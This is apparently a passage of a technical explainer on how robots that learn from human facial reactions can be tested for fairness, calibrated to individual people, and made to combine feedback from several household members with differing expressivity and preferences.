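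| Cui and colleagues, recorded reactions | No | 17 | 0.63 |
| Cui and colleagues, live taxi | Yes | 10 | 0.79 |
| *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* | No | 26 | 0.53 |
| Stiber and colleagues, robot arm | Yes | 14 | 0.69 |
| Zhang and colleagues, robot photographer | Yes | 40 | 0.43 |

By the same formula, Kavanagh and colleagues' 47 people were enough to detect a correlation of about 0.40.

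Weaker correlations can still matter to the least expressive people. Suppose accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. With a correlation of 0.3, someone whose expressivity is two standard deviations below average would lose 6 points of accuracy on average. A test with 17 people would probably miss a correlation this weak, so a builder who finds no significant link can't conclude that the robot is fair.

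The formula is also optimistic, because it takes the measured scores at face value. Errors in measuring either quantity weaken the correlation that the builder sees. In Kavanagh and colleagues' unscripted calls, differences between people accounted for 58% of the variation in the amount of facial movement, and the rest varied from call to call. If a builder's measure of expressivity is about as steady, and each person's accuracy comes from 20 events, a true correlation of 0.5 will look like 0.27. Detecting it would take about 102 people instead of 29. With 100 events each, it would take about 62. (This assumes an average accuracy of 75% and the same 10-point spread between people.)

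A builder who can't test that many participants can instead recruit people with very still or very mobile faces. This makes a difference easier to find, but it also inflates the correlation, so the builder should report how many points of accuracy separate the two groups.

### People who vanish from the results

Researchers routinely exclude participants whose faces the software can't track. Choi and colleagues dropped the seven people whose faces the software scored abnormally high and three others who looked drowsy or often covered their faces. *Illness Severity in Psychotic Disorders Amplifies Anterior Insula's Sensitivity to Unreciprocated Smiles* excluded two people because the software lost their facial landmarks in more than 10% of frames. It excluded another seven because the researchers couldn't estimate when their smiles began in more than 30% of trials. A rule like that may well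 remove people who hardly smile.

Excluding people who are measured badly can be reasonable in a study of emotion, where bad measurements would distort the results. In a test of a robot, it hides the failures the test is meant to find, because a robot in use has to work with whoever owns it.

Suppose a builder recruits 50 people, ten of them over 75. The software can't track five of the older people, and the learner is right 85% of the time for everyone else. If the builder drops those five, the reported accuracy is 85% for both age groups. If the builder keeps them and counts the learner as guessing, and so right half the time, the overall figure falls only to 81.5%, but the figure for people over 75 falls to 67.5%. Dropping people with still faces also removes the low end of the expressivity range, where a link between expressivity and accuracy would be easiest to see.

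The builder should therefore set the rules for excluding people before the test starts, and publish how many people from each group were left out and why. Equipment failures, such as a broken camera, are a fair reason to leave someone out. If the camera worked but the software couldn't find the person's face, the results should include that person and count the case as a software failure.

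## Calibrating the learner to one person

If a test shows that a learner reads some people badly, its builder can calibrate it, which means adjusting it to one person's resting level, gain, noise, delay or pattern of movement. Some methods need a few seconds of video, while others require the owner to answer dozens of questions.

Teachers A and B show what each method corrects. A has b = 0, g = 2 and σ = 1. B, whose face looks slightly cross at rest and moves little, has b = −0.5, g = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. The robot still counts a score above 1 as approval and a score below −1 as disapproval.

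### Subtracting the resting face

The easiest method is to measure the teacher's face when nothing is happening and subtract that resting level from every later score. B's approvals then average 0.5 instead of 0, and the rule classifies 15.9% of them correctly, up from 2.3%. But the share of B's disapprovals it classifies correctly falls from 50% to 15.9%, because B's cross-looking resting face no longer helps move those scores past the cut-off.

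After the subtraction, the robot detects less of B's feedback in total, but what it detects is balanced. When B liked seven in ten of its actions, the uncalibrated robot received −0.15 per action and learned to do nothing. The calibrated robot receives +0.06, so acting is rewarded on average.

To calibrate, the robot has to measure the person's neutral face. Noldus' *FaceReader 10*, the latest manual for the commercial program that missed so many synthetic faces, specifies at least 100 neutral images, or just over three seconds of video at 30 images a second. But people don't always look neutral when asked to. Suppose A smiles politely at the camera, with a score of 1, and the software records this as A's neutral face. A's approvals now average 1, so the rule detects only half of them but 97.7% of A's disapprovals, which is the kind of bias that calibration was supposed to remove for B.

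Noldus recommends calibrating only for people whose faces show a consistent bias, and only after checking that a different camera position or better lighting doesn't remove it. The company warns that calibration may make the analysis less accurate for anyone else.

The alternative is to estimate the resting face from ordinary footage. Baltrušaitis, Mahmoud and Robinson report in *Cross-dataset learning and person-specific normalisation for automatic Action Unit detection* that their software improved when they used medians to correct for each person's neutral expression. A few big smiles hardly change the median, but this method works only if the face is neutral most of the time. People's faces usually are neutral around robots, according to Candon (2024) in *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback*, a research plan for robots that combine facial reactions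 with direct answers.

It stops being true if the builder averages only the seconds after the robot has done something. Suppose 90% of what B sees in those seconds is bad. B's average score is then −0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.9. B's disapprovals average −1, so subtracting this average leaves them at −0.1, whereas subtracting B's real resting level would leave them at −0.5. B's rare approvals become +0.9. If the robot goes by the sign of the score, it reads 58% of B's disapprovals correctly instead of 84%.

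The median does no better here, since most of the scores are disapprovals. The error grows the more often a robot annoys its owner, because annoyance then looks more like the owner's normal expression. The builder can avoid this by measuring the resting level over all the footage, including long stretches when the robot is idle.

### Scaling by the person's own range

The robot can also calibrate without labels by measuring how widely a teacher's scores vary and rescaling them to a standard spread. Cowen and colleagues did this for whole countries, but a robot can do it for one face.

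If a teacher approves and disapproves equally often, the standard deviation of their scores is √(g² + σ²), which is 2.24 for A and 0.71 for B. Multiplying B's scores by 3.16 gives them the same standard deviation as A's. The rule then classifies 64% of B's approvals correctly and 5% as disapprovals.

The result depends on the footage. During an hour when the robot does nothing, the scores contain only noise, with a spread of 1 for A and 0.5 for B. A robot calibrated on that hour would only double B's scores and would detect half of B's approvals.

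Scaling can turn measurement noise into false feedback when a person's face hardly moves. Suppose someone's face is completely paralysed, so that g = 0, and flicker in the software's measurements gives the scores a spread of 0.1. Matching that spread to A's multiplies the flicker by 22. The rule then records approval after 33% of events and disapproval after another 33%, whatever the person thinks. Without scaling, it would have recorded nothing, and the builder could have seen that the face wasn't providing feedback.

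A simple safeguard is to measure how much the software's scores vary on a still photograph of the person, and not to scale them if they vary only slightly more on video. This won't catch someone whose face moves a lot for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as talking or chewing. That person's scores vary widely, so scaling shrinks all of them, including the scores for real reactions to the robot.

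Teacher C smiles when the robot fails, and neither subtraction nor scaling can correct for this. The robot has to find out what C thought of its performance.

### Estimating gain and noise from labelled moments

A labelled moment is an event that the robot knows the teacher liked or disliked, usually because it asked. The robot averages the teacher's scores after events they liked and, separately, after events they disliked. Half the difference between the two averages is the gain, half their sum is the resting level, and the scatter around each average gives σ. If the gain is negative, as it would be for C, the robot reverses the sign.

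With n labelled moments, half of them approvals, the typical error in the estimated gain is σ/√n. The table shows how many labels this implies. The label counts for the sign are large enough that the true gain is at least two typical errors from zero, which gives the right sign about 98% of the time. The last row describes a person whose annoyance shows as faintly as anger did in the experiments that Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed, where the correlation within one person was 0.19.

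| Teacher | Labels to find the sign | Labels for an error of 25% | Labels for an error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| Someone with faint reactions | 107 | 427 | 2,670 |

The number of labels needed depends on the ratio of noise to gain. B's face moves a quarter as much as A's, so B would need 16 times as many labels if their faces were equally noisy. Because B's face is less noisy, B needs only four times as many. The person in the last row would have to answer questions for months and would benefit less than A did from two answers.

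The labels also need to be reasonably balanced. If B answers 20 questions and dislikes what the robot did in 18 of them, the answers give about as precise an estimate of the gain as seven evenly split ones would.

Until a robot has enough labels from a teacher, it can start from the average gain in its training data and move towards the gain estimated from that teacher's labels. The usual formula gives the teacher's own estimate a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), where τ is the spread of gains between people. Suppose the average gain is 1.25 and τ is 0.5. After four labels, the combined estimate averages 0.65 for B, close to the true 0.5, but only −0.38 for C, whose true gain is −2. After 16 labels, C's estimate averages only −1.35. Starting from the average lets the robot ask most people fewer questions, but makes its early estimates worse for people who are unlike everyone else.

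The builder can also use labelled moments to estimate how late a teacher reacts, by trying several time windows and keeping the one that best separates likes from dislikes. With few labels, this search can easily pick up chance patterns. If a face carried no information and the builder tried ten independent windows, there would be a 37% chance that at least one showed a gain at least two standard errors from zero.

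### When to ask

Candon suggests that a robot could use a person's facial expressions to decide when to ask for feedback. In one example, a person making pizza with a robot frowns when it chops the peppers too early, glances at the "bad" button, and decides that the mistake isn't worth reporting. The robot could ask at that point. More generally, it could predict how people usually respond to an action and ask when someone's actual response is very different. Candon also reports that reminders to give feedback, delivered just before a robot changed its behaviour, led people to give feedback sooner and more often.

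These are good ways to find out what someone wants but bad ways to estimate gain. If the robot asks B only when the score is at least 1 away from B's resting level, it collects the few occasions when noise exaggerated B's reaction. B's estimated gain then averages about 1.2, although the true value is 0.5. The robot will expect B to react far more visibly than B does, and will mistake ordinary reactions for lukewarm ones. To avoid this, it should ask some questions at random moments and estimate the gain from those answers alone.

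### Why B's face still counts for less

Once the robot knows B's gain, it can multiply B's scores by four to match A's. The table shows how the fixed rule performs at each stage.

| | Approvals read correctly | Disapprovals read correctly | Approvals read backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, uncalibrated | 2.3% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| B, resting level removed | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| B, spread also matched to A's | 64.3% | 64.3% | 5.1% |
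| B, gain matched to A's instead | 69.1% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| A | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.1% |

Amplifying B's reactions raised the average of B's approvals to 2, the same as A's, but it also raised B's noise from 0.5 to 2. The rule therefore counts 6.7% of B's approvals as disapprovals, compared with 0.1% of A's. Before the builder amplified them, most of these misleading reactions were too small to count.

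The builder may prefer to fit each teacher's slope separately by least squares, as the pooled model did for everyone together. The best slope for one person is g / (g² + σ²), which is 0.4 for A and 1 for B. An average approval then scores 0.8 from A and 0.5 from B, compared with 0.91 and 0.23 under the pooled model. B's share is now much larger, but it is still smaller than A's because least squares pulls unreliable readings towards zero.

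Replacing the cut-offs with a probability for each reaction is better still. For an average approval, the log-odds are 2g²/σ², which is 8 for A and 2 for B, so one reaction from A carries as much evidence as four from B. Averaging four of B's reactions halves the noise to 0.25, which makes B as readable as A.

No choice of scale can change this ratio, so the robot either has to watch B for four times as long or get its information from somewhere other than this score. (What it should do when A and B disagree about the same mug is a separate problem, which arises when a robot combines several teachers.)

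### Training a personal reaction mapping

All the methods so far keep the same score and adjust the numbers. If a teacher shows annoyance through a facial movement that the score leaves out, the builder has to change the reaction mapping. Teacher E's mapping needs this kind of change because the upper lip showed annoyance better than the smile and brow did.

Engineers usually fine-tune a model trained on many people by continuing its training on one person's labelled reactions. Fine-tuning needs less data than training a new model, but it still needs labels, and *Progressive Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Personalized Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) points out that labels from that person are often unavailable outside the laboratory.

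In the neck-camera study, which reports the most striking benefit for robots, Parreira and colleagues showed 25 people 30 short clips. Ten clips were uneventful, and the other 20 showed people or robots failing. The researchers trained models to tell from a viewer's reaction which kind of clip was playing. They also filmed the viewers with an ordinary camera and measured their faces with OpenFace.

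| | New people | With 5% of the person's own data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFace measurements | 61% | 79% |
| Neck camera | 66% | 85% |

The benefit of calibrating on 5% of one person's data, only about 15 seconds of video, is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers drew the 5% at random from individual frames, recorded at 12 a second. Each person supplied about 119 frames per clip, so the sample would almost always include several frames from every clip. All the frames from a clip carried the same label, so a model could do well just by recognising the clip. The experiment with three successive robot failures had a similar weakness.

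The two OpenFace figures also come from different kinds of model, so the difference between them may not be due entirely to the person's own data. With 45% of each person's data, the ordinary camera did slightly better than the neck camera.

The fair test is to train on some clips and measure accuracy on others. Nobody has reported such a test for these recordings. In the experiment with three failures, though, accuracy was about 20 points lower when the personal models were tested on reactions to later failures.

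A news article by Matheson, *Helping computers perceive human emotions*, describes a similar result from the MIT Media Lab. Michael Feffer, Oggi Rudovic and Rosalind Picard trained a separate small network on each of nine people in video calls, plus another network to estimate which of the nine best suited a new face. After further training on 5 to 10% of the frames from nine new people, the system scored the rest of their frames much more accurately than conventional models. The test frames again came from the same videos as the training frames.

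### Which people gain from a personal model

Averages can hide the people personalisation doesn't help. The best evidence on this comes from *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* (Rudovic, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which describes a system for 35 autistic children, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia. Each child spent about 25 minutes in a therapy session with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Five trained coders rated how pleasant each child's emotional state was and how excited and engaged the child was.

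The researchers trained one network on all the children. They then made copies of its later layers for each country, each gender and finally each child, and fine-tuned the copies. Agreement with the coders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.54 to 0.59 on average. The personal networks were significantly better at judging engagement for 31 of the 35 children, and better on all three ratings for 15.

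Personalisation made the results worse for some children, including the only two girls in the Japanese group. Their part of the network had so little data that it learned quirks of their recordings. Among the other children, the more important finding for someone building a robot is that personalisation helped most in the middle of the range. It made little difference for children on whom the shared network was already very accurate or very inaccurate. The researchers suggest that the children in the inaccurate group express themselves in especially varied ways and that the system would need more data from them.

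That is discouraging, since those children most needed the help. The study also probably overstates the benefit of personalisation, because the researchers divided each child's single session at random into training and test data. Adults labelled the data by watching the videos, so a personal network could have learned to repeat their misunderstandings of a particular child. The study used body movement, voice and signals from a wristband as well as the face, and body movement was the most useful of these.

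The amount of data needed from each person probably varies, but the first few labels tend to help most. *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (2026) reports this pattern for a system that reads emotion from eye movements. The system scored 75.5% on new users. Using 1% of a user's data raised the score by 2.3 points. The score reached 84.2% with 20% of the data, but improved little beyond 10%.

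### Personalising without labels

Several recent methods try to get the benefits of a personal model from video alone. *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (Sharafi, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) adapts to a new person using only a few frames in which they look neutral. The method first trains a network to convert one person's facial features into another's while keeping the expression the same. It then uses the neutral frames to adapt this network, which translates the new person's features into a form that the original expression-recognition model handles well.

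The method was tested on ten people from a collection of pain videos recorded in a laboratory. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, including those for one participant over 60.

| | Average of ten people | The older participant |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 65 | 46 |
| Adapted with neutral frames | 78 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned with labelled reactions | 90 | 92 |

Sharafi and colleagues explain that pain reactions in this person's age group tend to be weaker and more varied, and that the adapted model missed many of them. But the last row, which is meant as an ideal for comparison and may be optimistic, suggests that the face was readable. Neutral frames show only the face at rest, so the method has to learn how a face moves in pain from people in the training data. Matching the older participant with younger people who had similar expressions raised the score by about seven points, but most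 of the gap remained.

Three older adaptation methods did worse than no adaptation, and two of them averaged 48. They are designed to use examples of every expression but received only neutral ones. The paper also reports results for three other collections, but two of these can't show who benefits. In one, each method changes all ten people's scores by exactly the same number of points, and in the other by the same proportion. Separate measurements of ten people would be very unlikely to produce such uniform changes.

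*Disentangled Source-Free Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition with Neutral Target Data* (2025) describes software that generates a person's missing expressions from a short neutral video and trains on them. It averaged 68 on the pain videos. A generated grimace shows how the person would look if they grimaced as other people do, so training on it may teach the software the wrong expression for someone with an unusual face.

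Other systems keep adapting while they are in use. They guess what an expression means, then use that guess as a label when interpreting the next expression, so errors can accumulate. *Test-Time Adaptation via Cache Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition in Videos* (Sharafi, Zeeshan and colleagues, 2026) limits this by storing an example as reliable only if it passes three checks. The guess must match the majority of guesses from recent frames, the model must be confident, and the example must resemble stored examples of the same expression from similar people. The method did better than earlier ones on videos of pain, stress and hesitation.

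These checks catch unstable guesses, but they wouldn't catch a consistent mistake. C's smile at a broken plate would pass all three because it is steady, looks clearly happy, and resembles other people's happy smiles.

Guessed labels also make faces seem clearer than they are. Suppose the robot labels each of B's reactions by its sign, then estimates the gain and noise from those labels. Every reaction that pointed the wrong way counts as correct, so the estimated gain rises from 0.5 to 0.58, the estimated noise falls from 0.5 to 0.40, and the robot gives each reaction about twice the weight it should. A paralysed face, whose true gain is zero, would get an estimated gain of 0.8 times the noise. A robot can safely use guessed labels to follow small changes in someone it already reads well, but it needs real answers to find out whether it can read that person.

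### Learning what silence means

A robot that works with probabilities needs no special rule for faint reactions, because a small movement counts as weak evidence. Silence is still a problem if the robot uses cut-offs, or if the teacher uses buttons or words and often gives no feedback.

Loftin and colleagues' adaptive learner estimates how often each teacher stays silent after right and wrong actions. It starts with situations where explicit feedback has already made the right action fairly clear, counts the silences there, and uses the counts to interpret silence elsewhere. This improves its guesses about the right actions, which improves the counts, and it repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The method allows for mistakes by the teacher, which made up about 8.5% of explicit feedback in two of the studies.

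In a simulation, Loftin and colleagues measured how a wrong assumption about a trainer's silence affects learning. The simulated trainer rewarded most correct actions and usually ignored wrong ones. A learner given this pattern in advance identified the trainer's goal after 65 steps on average, and one that had to infer it took 69. A learner that ignored silence took 153, and one that treated silence as approval failed to learn the task in most runs.

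Under the original fixed rule, one silence from B makes approval 66% likely, and three silences after the same action raise this to 87% if the silences are independent. These figures apply only before calibration. Once the robot subtracts B's resting level, B's score falls between the cut-offs after 84% of approvals and 84% of disapprovals, so silence is no longer evidence of either. The robot has to relearn what silence means each time the builder recalibrates its reading of the face.

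Another experiment suggests that a learner should treat silence as approval by default, the opposite of what would suit most of Loftin and colleagues' trainers. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged the moves of a Pac-Man character. They were silent 30% of the time, and the program learned best when it took silence to mean "good", even when the researchers had told people that it would take silence to mean it could have done better.

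The task explains part of this, because the moves in the videos were better than random ones, so a program that took every move as good also beat one that took every move as bad. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that silence may mean "acceptable" from some teachers, "wrong" from others and nothing from the rest, and that a learner could fit its interpretation to each teacher. A builder has little reason to choose one interpretation for everybody when the results of the two experiments conflict so much.

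A teacher's habits can change too. In one of Loftin and colleagues' studies, people in about 7% of sessions began by mainly rewarding correct actions and later responded to wrong ones as well. The method assumes fixed habits, so it would be slow to detect such a change.

### Keeping the calibration up to date

A calibration describes a person at the time it is made. Matheson mentions that people's expressions vary with the time of day, how much they have slept and how well they know the person they are talking to. Candon reports that people's reactions to a robot also depend on what it has done before.

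Noldus tells users to recalibrate whenever they switch to a different face model, the part of the program that locates and describes the face. A robot likewise needs recalibrating when its maker updates its software.

The resting level is easy to keep current because a running median over all footage needs no labels. The gain is harder to update because it requires labels. A robot can keep a running estimate in which each new labelled moment has a weight of 10% and the weight of older ones gradually shrinks. This estimate is about as precise as an equally weighted average of 19 labels, which for B means an error of 23%. If the gain changes, the estimate takes about seven new labels to move halfway to the new value. A smaller weight makes the estimate steadier but slower to adapt.

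At two questions a day, seven labels take more than three days. That is fast enough to track the changes most illnesses cause, but too slow for teacher F, whose gain halves each time a dose of Parkinson's medicine wears off. The running estimate would settle between F's two gains and be wrong whether or not the medicine was working.

Keeping two sets of settings and switching between them would work better. If the robot subtracts the right resting level and halves the cut-offs for F's off hours, its average reward in those hours rises from −0.04 per action to 0.25, compared with 0.34 when the medicine is working. The robot may still come to prefer whatever it does after F's morning dose, but the difference in average reward falls from 0.38 to 0.09.

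Before correcting for a falling gain, the robot should ask F how much the laundry still matters to them, because an answer of "good" or "bad" doesn't include this.

Some calibrations will make the robot worse, as they did for some of the autistic children. The robot should keep its old settings and compare both versions on labelled moments from after the new calibration, since neither version was fitted to them. If the new version reads its owner less accurately, the robot can return to the old settings.

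## Combining teachers who show different amounts

If A and B live in the same house, the robot has to combine their reactions. When they are judging the same thing, such as whether the robot has dropped a cup, it should rely more on the clearer face. But when they want different things, A's clearer face is no reason to give A more influence, though many ways of combining feedback do so anyway.

### When teachers judge the same thing

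Suppose A and B both dislike dropped cups, and drops are as likely as safe deliveries. A calibrated robot that sees one reaction from each does best by adding the log-odds from the two reactions, which average 8 for A and 2 for B. The combined judgement is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% using A's face alone.

If the robot instead matched their gains and gave both faces equal weight, it would be right only 96.3% of the time. That is worse than ignoring B, because the matching also amplifies B's noise. (Adding log-odds assumes that the noise in the two faces is unrelated. If A and B are laughing at each other's jokes, the robot will be too confident.)

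Often nobody knows in advance how reliable each person is. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces one solution to Dawid and Skene in 1979, who estimated the right answers and each person's error rate together. Their method starts from a guess at the answers, checks each person against it, gives accurate people more weight, and repeats with the improved answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) applies the idea to learning agents by estimating each trainer's reliability as the feedback arrives, and *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) does so by combining good-or-bad answers using the estimated probability that each trainer is correct.

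In a simple version, someone who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time, zero at 50%, and −1.4 at 20%. A negative weight would help with teacher C, who smiles when the robot fails. If two other people usually agree about dropped cups and C's face usually contradicts them, the robot can learn to reverse C's smiles without asking C anything.

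Reliability also affects whom the robot should ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, studied teachers who compare two options and pick the better one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the difference in reward between the options and β is how consistently the teacher chooses well. They found that a less consistent teacher can be more informative. A teacher with β = 4 picks the better option 98% of the time when Δ is 1 and almost always when Δ is 2, so the answers barely distinguish a small difference from a larger one. With β = 1, the figures are 73% and 88%, and the mistakes help to show how large the difference is. In simulations with 21 teachers, the best strategy was to ask consistent teachers early on, to learn which option was better, and less consistent ones later, to learn by how much.

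This is no reason to prefer noisy faces. A facial score already rises with strength of feeling, so less noise is always better. But β and Δ, like g and v, matter only through their product, so a careless teacher with a strong preference can give the same answers as a careful teacher with a weak one. Barnett and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot knows every β and that all teachers share one reward function. They leave teachers with different tastes to future work.

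*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also allows for differences in teachers' expertise and in what it costs to ask each of them. A robot that chose teachers only for cheap, clear answers could rarely consult B. That would be sensible when it is learning about dropped cups, but unfair when it is learning about anything A and B disagree on.

### When teachers want different things

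A wants the mugs on the shelf (option P), and B wants them in the dishwasher (option Q). They feel equally strongly. The robot tries both places and adds up the average scores.

| | P, the shelf | Q, the dishwasher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 2 − 1 = +1 | −2 + 0 = −2 | P wins by 3 |
| Resting level removed | 2 − 0.5 = +1.5 | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 | P wins by 3 |
| Gain matched as well | 2 − 2 = 0 | −2 + 2 = 0 | Tie |

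Removing B's resting level doesn't help, because it shifts both of B's scores by the same amount. The choice depends on the gap between each person's scores for the two places, which is 4 for A and 1 for B. A therefore counts four times as much as B, and would outvote three people like B who all wanted the dishwasher.

The same thing happens with written ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) notes that harsh raters give scores of greater magnitude, which dominate the average, and that this is undesirable if all raters are equally trustworthy. One remedy it examines is scaling each rater's scores to the same mean and spread.

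Weighting people by reliability makes matters worse here. Suppose two housemates want the shelf, and B's reactions contradict theirs 80% of the time. A method that assumes one right answer will estimate that B is right only 20% of the time and give B a weight of −1.4. Every time B frowns at a mug on the shelf, the robot becomes more confident that the shelf is correct. Unless it asks, the robot can't distinguish someone who wants the opposite from someone like C.

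The builder has to decide which events have a right answer and which are matters of taste. For matters of taste, the robot should estimate each person's wishes separately, on that person's own scale, before combining them.

This takes longer for B. Once the robot knows the gains, the typical error in its estimate of how someone feels about one place is σ/(g√n) after n reactions. To reduce this error to 0.1, on a scale where full approval is 1, the robot needs 25 reactions from A and 100 from B. If it puts away ten mugs a day, half in each place, it will have enough reactions from A after five days and from B after 20. It needs far fewer reactions to find out only which place B prefers. Four reactions to each place are enough for 99.8% certainty, compared with one to each place for A.

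If the robot can't wait for more reactions, B will have less influence at first, even on a matched scale. With a least-squares slope for each person, A's approval counts as 0.8 and B's as 0.5 after one reaction each, but as 0.99 and 0.96 after 25. But if the robot overestimates B's gain by 25%, a typical error after 16 labelled moments, B's wishes will count 20% too little no matter how long it watches.

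### How much of A's advantage remains

Many systems learn from comparisons instead of scores. Suppose the robot compares one of each person's reactions to the shelf with one of their reactions to the dishwasher, and records which scored higher. The shelf scores higher 99.8% of the time for A, and the dishwasher scores higher 92.1% of the time for B. A's advantage then depends on how the robot uses these results.

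| What the robot adds up | A's say divided by B's |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, or the log-odds of each reaction | 4.0 |
| A personal reward fitted to the comparisons | 2.5 |
| Scores scaled to the same spread | 1.3 |
| The share of comparisons each place wins | 1.2 |
| Scores with the gain matched | 1.0 |

Counting comparisons removes most of A's advantage because a huge grin counts the same as a faint one. It also discards how much people care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if engineers pool comparisons from people with different wishes and fit one reward in the usual way, that reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

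In a hypothetical shared house, a robot announces itself when it enters a room. Eight of the ten residents find this mildly annoying and lose 1 each. The other two are blind and gain 10 each. Announcing has a net benefit of 12, but 80% of the comparisons favour silence, so the pooled reward does too. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method using only such comparisons can always identify the option with the highest average benefit. They add that giving more weight to extreme preferences has its own dangers.

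Their method estimates a range of rewards for each option, which can help a builder notice that people are judging by different standards. In a test on chatbot ratings, the options themselves explained 0.89 of the variation when raters judged only helpfulness, 0.77 when they judged only harmlessness, and 0.53 when the two sets of ratings were combined. Noisy judgements also lower this share, so a low share in a household could mean that people disagree or that their faces are hard to read.

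*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes proofs that a pooled reward built as a weighted sum of features can rank an option above one that everybody prefers to it, even after the best possible training.

The alternative is to learn a separate reward for each person. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a short numerical description of each user from a few comparisons and feed it into a shared reward model. In simulated tasks, such as moving a bowl to where a particular user wanted it, this worked much better than using one reward for everybody.

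Poddar and colleagues also found that the learned rewards differed vastly in scale from user to user. This is likely when rewards are fitted to comparisons, because someone who always chooses the same way gets larger and larger reward differences, however little they care. For A and B, the fitted rewards put the two places 6.1 and 2.5 apart, so adding them would again favour the person with the clearer face. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the probability that the user prefers that outcome to others, which always lies between 0 and 1. They did this to improve training, but it also reduces A's advantage to the 1.2 in the table. Their system serves one user at a time, so it doesn't resolve where the mugs should go in a shared kitchen.

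*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) handles conflicts between teachers by learning a reward for each one, then training a set of policies that give the teachers different relative weights. In four simulated tasks, this worked better than either pooling the feedback or averaging the separate rewards. The teachers were scripted to have different preferences, such as fast or energy-saving movement.

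The comparison favours their method, however, because each teacher's result came from whichever policy in the set suited that teacher best, while the systems that pooled or averaged had only one policy. If A and B share a kitchen, they can't both have their favourite policy. Compared with another method that also had six policies, the new method was clearly better on one task out of four by a standard measure of the whole set. A trial with human feedback collected 200 comparisons from each teacher, but the teachers were the researchers themselves.

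Adikari and colleagues don't learn the proportions from feedback, so people have to choose a policy from the set. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tries to serve a whole population with a limited number of policies, so some people still share one. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes settling conflicts by weighing explicit arguments for and against each choice. It warns that a language model deciding alone could be biased and couldn't show how it reached its decision.

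### Whether everyone should count equally

Matching the gains assumes that A and B care equally. The labelled moments record only whether B liked something, not how much, so dividing by the gain sets everyone's ordinary approval to 1. If B cares half as much as A, the tie over the mugs is a mistake and A's preference should win.

Economists have long had the same difficulty with utility, a number that represents what someone prefers. As *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains, a person's choices, even between gambles, leave the unit of these numbers arbitrary. If all of B's utilities were doubled, they would still describe the same choices, so the choices alone can't show that B cares twice as much as A.

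Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, describe a broad consensus that comparing different people's utilities requires outside value judgements. They propose measuring everyone's utility in a common unit. Suppose A would do 10 extra minutes of housework to keep the mugs on the shelf, and B would do 20 to have them in the dishwasher. Measured in minutes, B's preference is stronger. This measure requires that an extra minute of housework matter equally to a given person wherever the robot puts the mugs.

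The choice of unit can still decide the outcome. If A would pay €10 and B, who has less money, would pay €5, A wins when the unit is euros. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical reasons, and they don't claim that their numbers measure how strongly people feel.

Another approach is to give everyone an equal say instead of trying to work out how strongly each person really feels. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons for doing this. It resembles giving each person one vote, and it stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating everything. Also, if the robot picks the option with the highest total on the equalised scales, no other option can be better for someone without being worse for someone else, however strongly people really feel. But both places for the mugs meet this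 condition, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

"Equal" can mean several things. The zero-one rule gives everyone the same range, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. According to Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this rule is unfair but is the only way to compare preferences. Weintraub thinks Hausman's arguments that it is the only way fail. *Statistical normalization methods* prefers to give everyone the same variance. Its arguments are mainly about weighing moral theories against each other, but it holds that they apply to people too.

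Suppose two housemates, Maya and Tom, score ten things the robot might do. Maya gives five of them 1 and five 0. Tom gives 1 to the one he loves, 0 to the one he hates, 0.55 to four others and 0.45 to the last four. In a typical dispute, the two options differ by 1 for Maya and 0.1 for Tom. If their scores are scaled to equal ranges, Maya's preference therefore counts ten times as much as Tom's. If they are scaled to equal variances, it counts 4.6 times as much. But equal variances also make Tom's preference between the thing he loves and the thing he hates count 2.2 times as much as Maya's preference between something she scored 1 and something she scored 0. The variances to equalize are those of the estimated wishes, because the variance of facial scores also includes noise.

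It also matters whether the robot equalises the teachers within each dispute or across all disputes together. If it equalises within each dispute, B gets as much say over the mugs, which B hardly cares about, as over whether the robot comes into the bedroom at night, which B hates. *Statistical normalization methods* shows that this can also produce circular choices, in which one option is preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Equalising across all disputes lets B have less say over the mugs and more over the bedroom.

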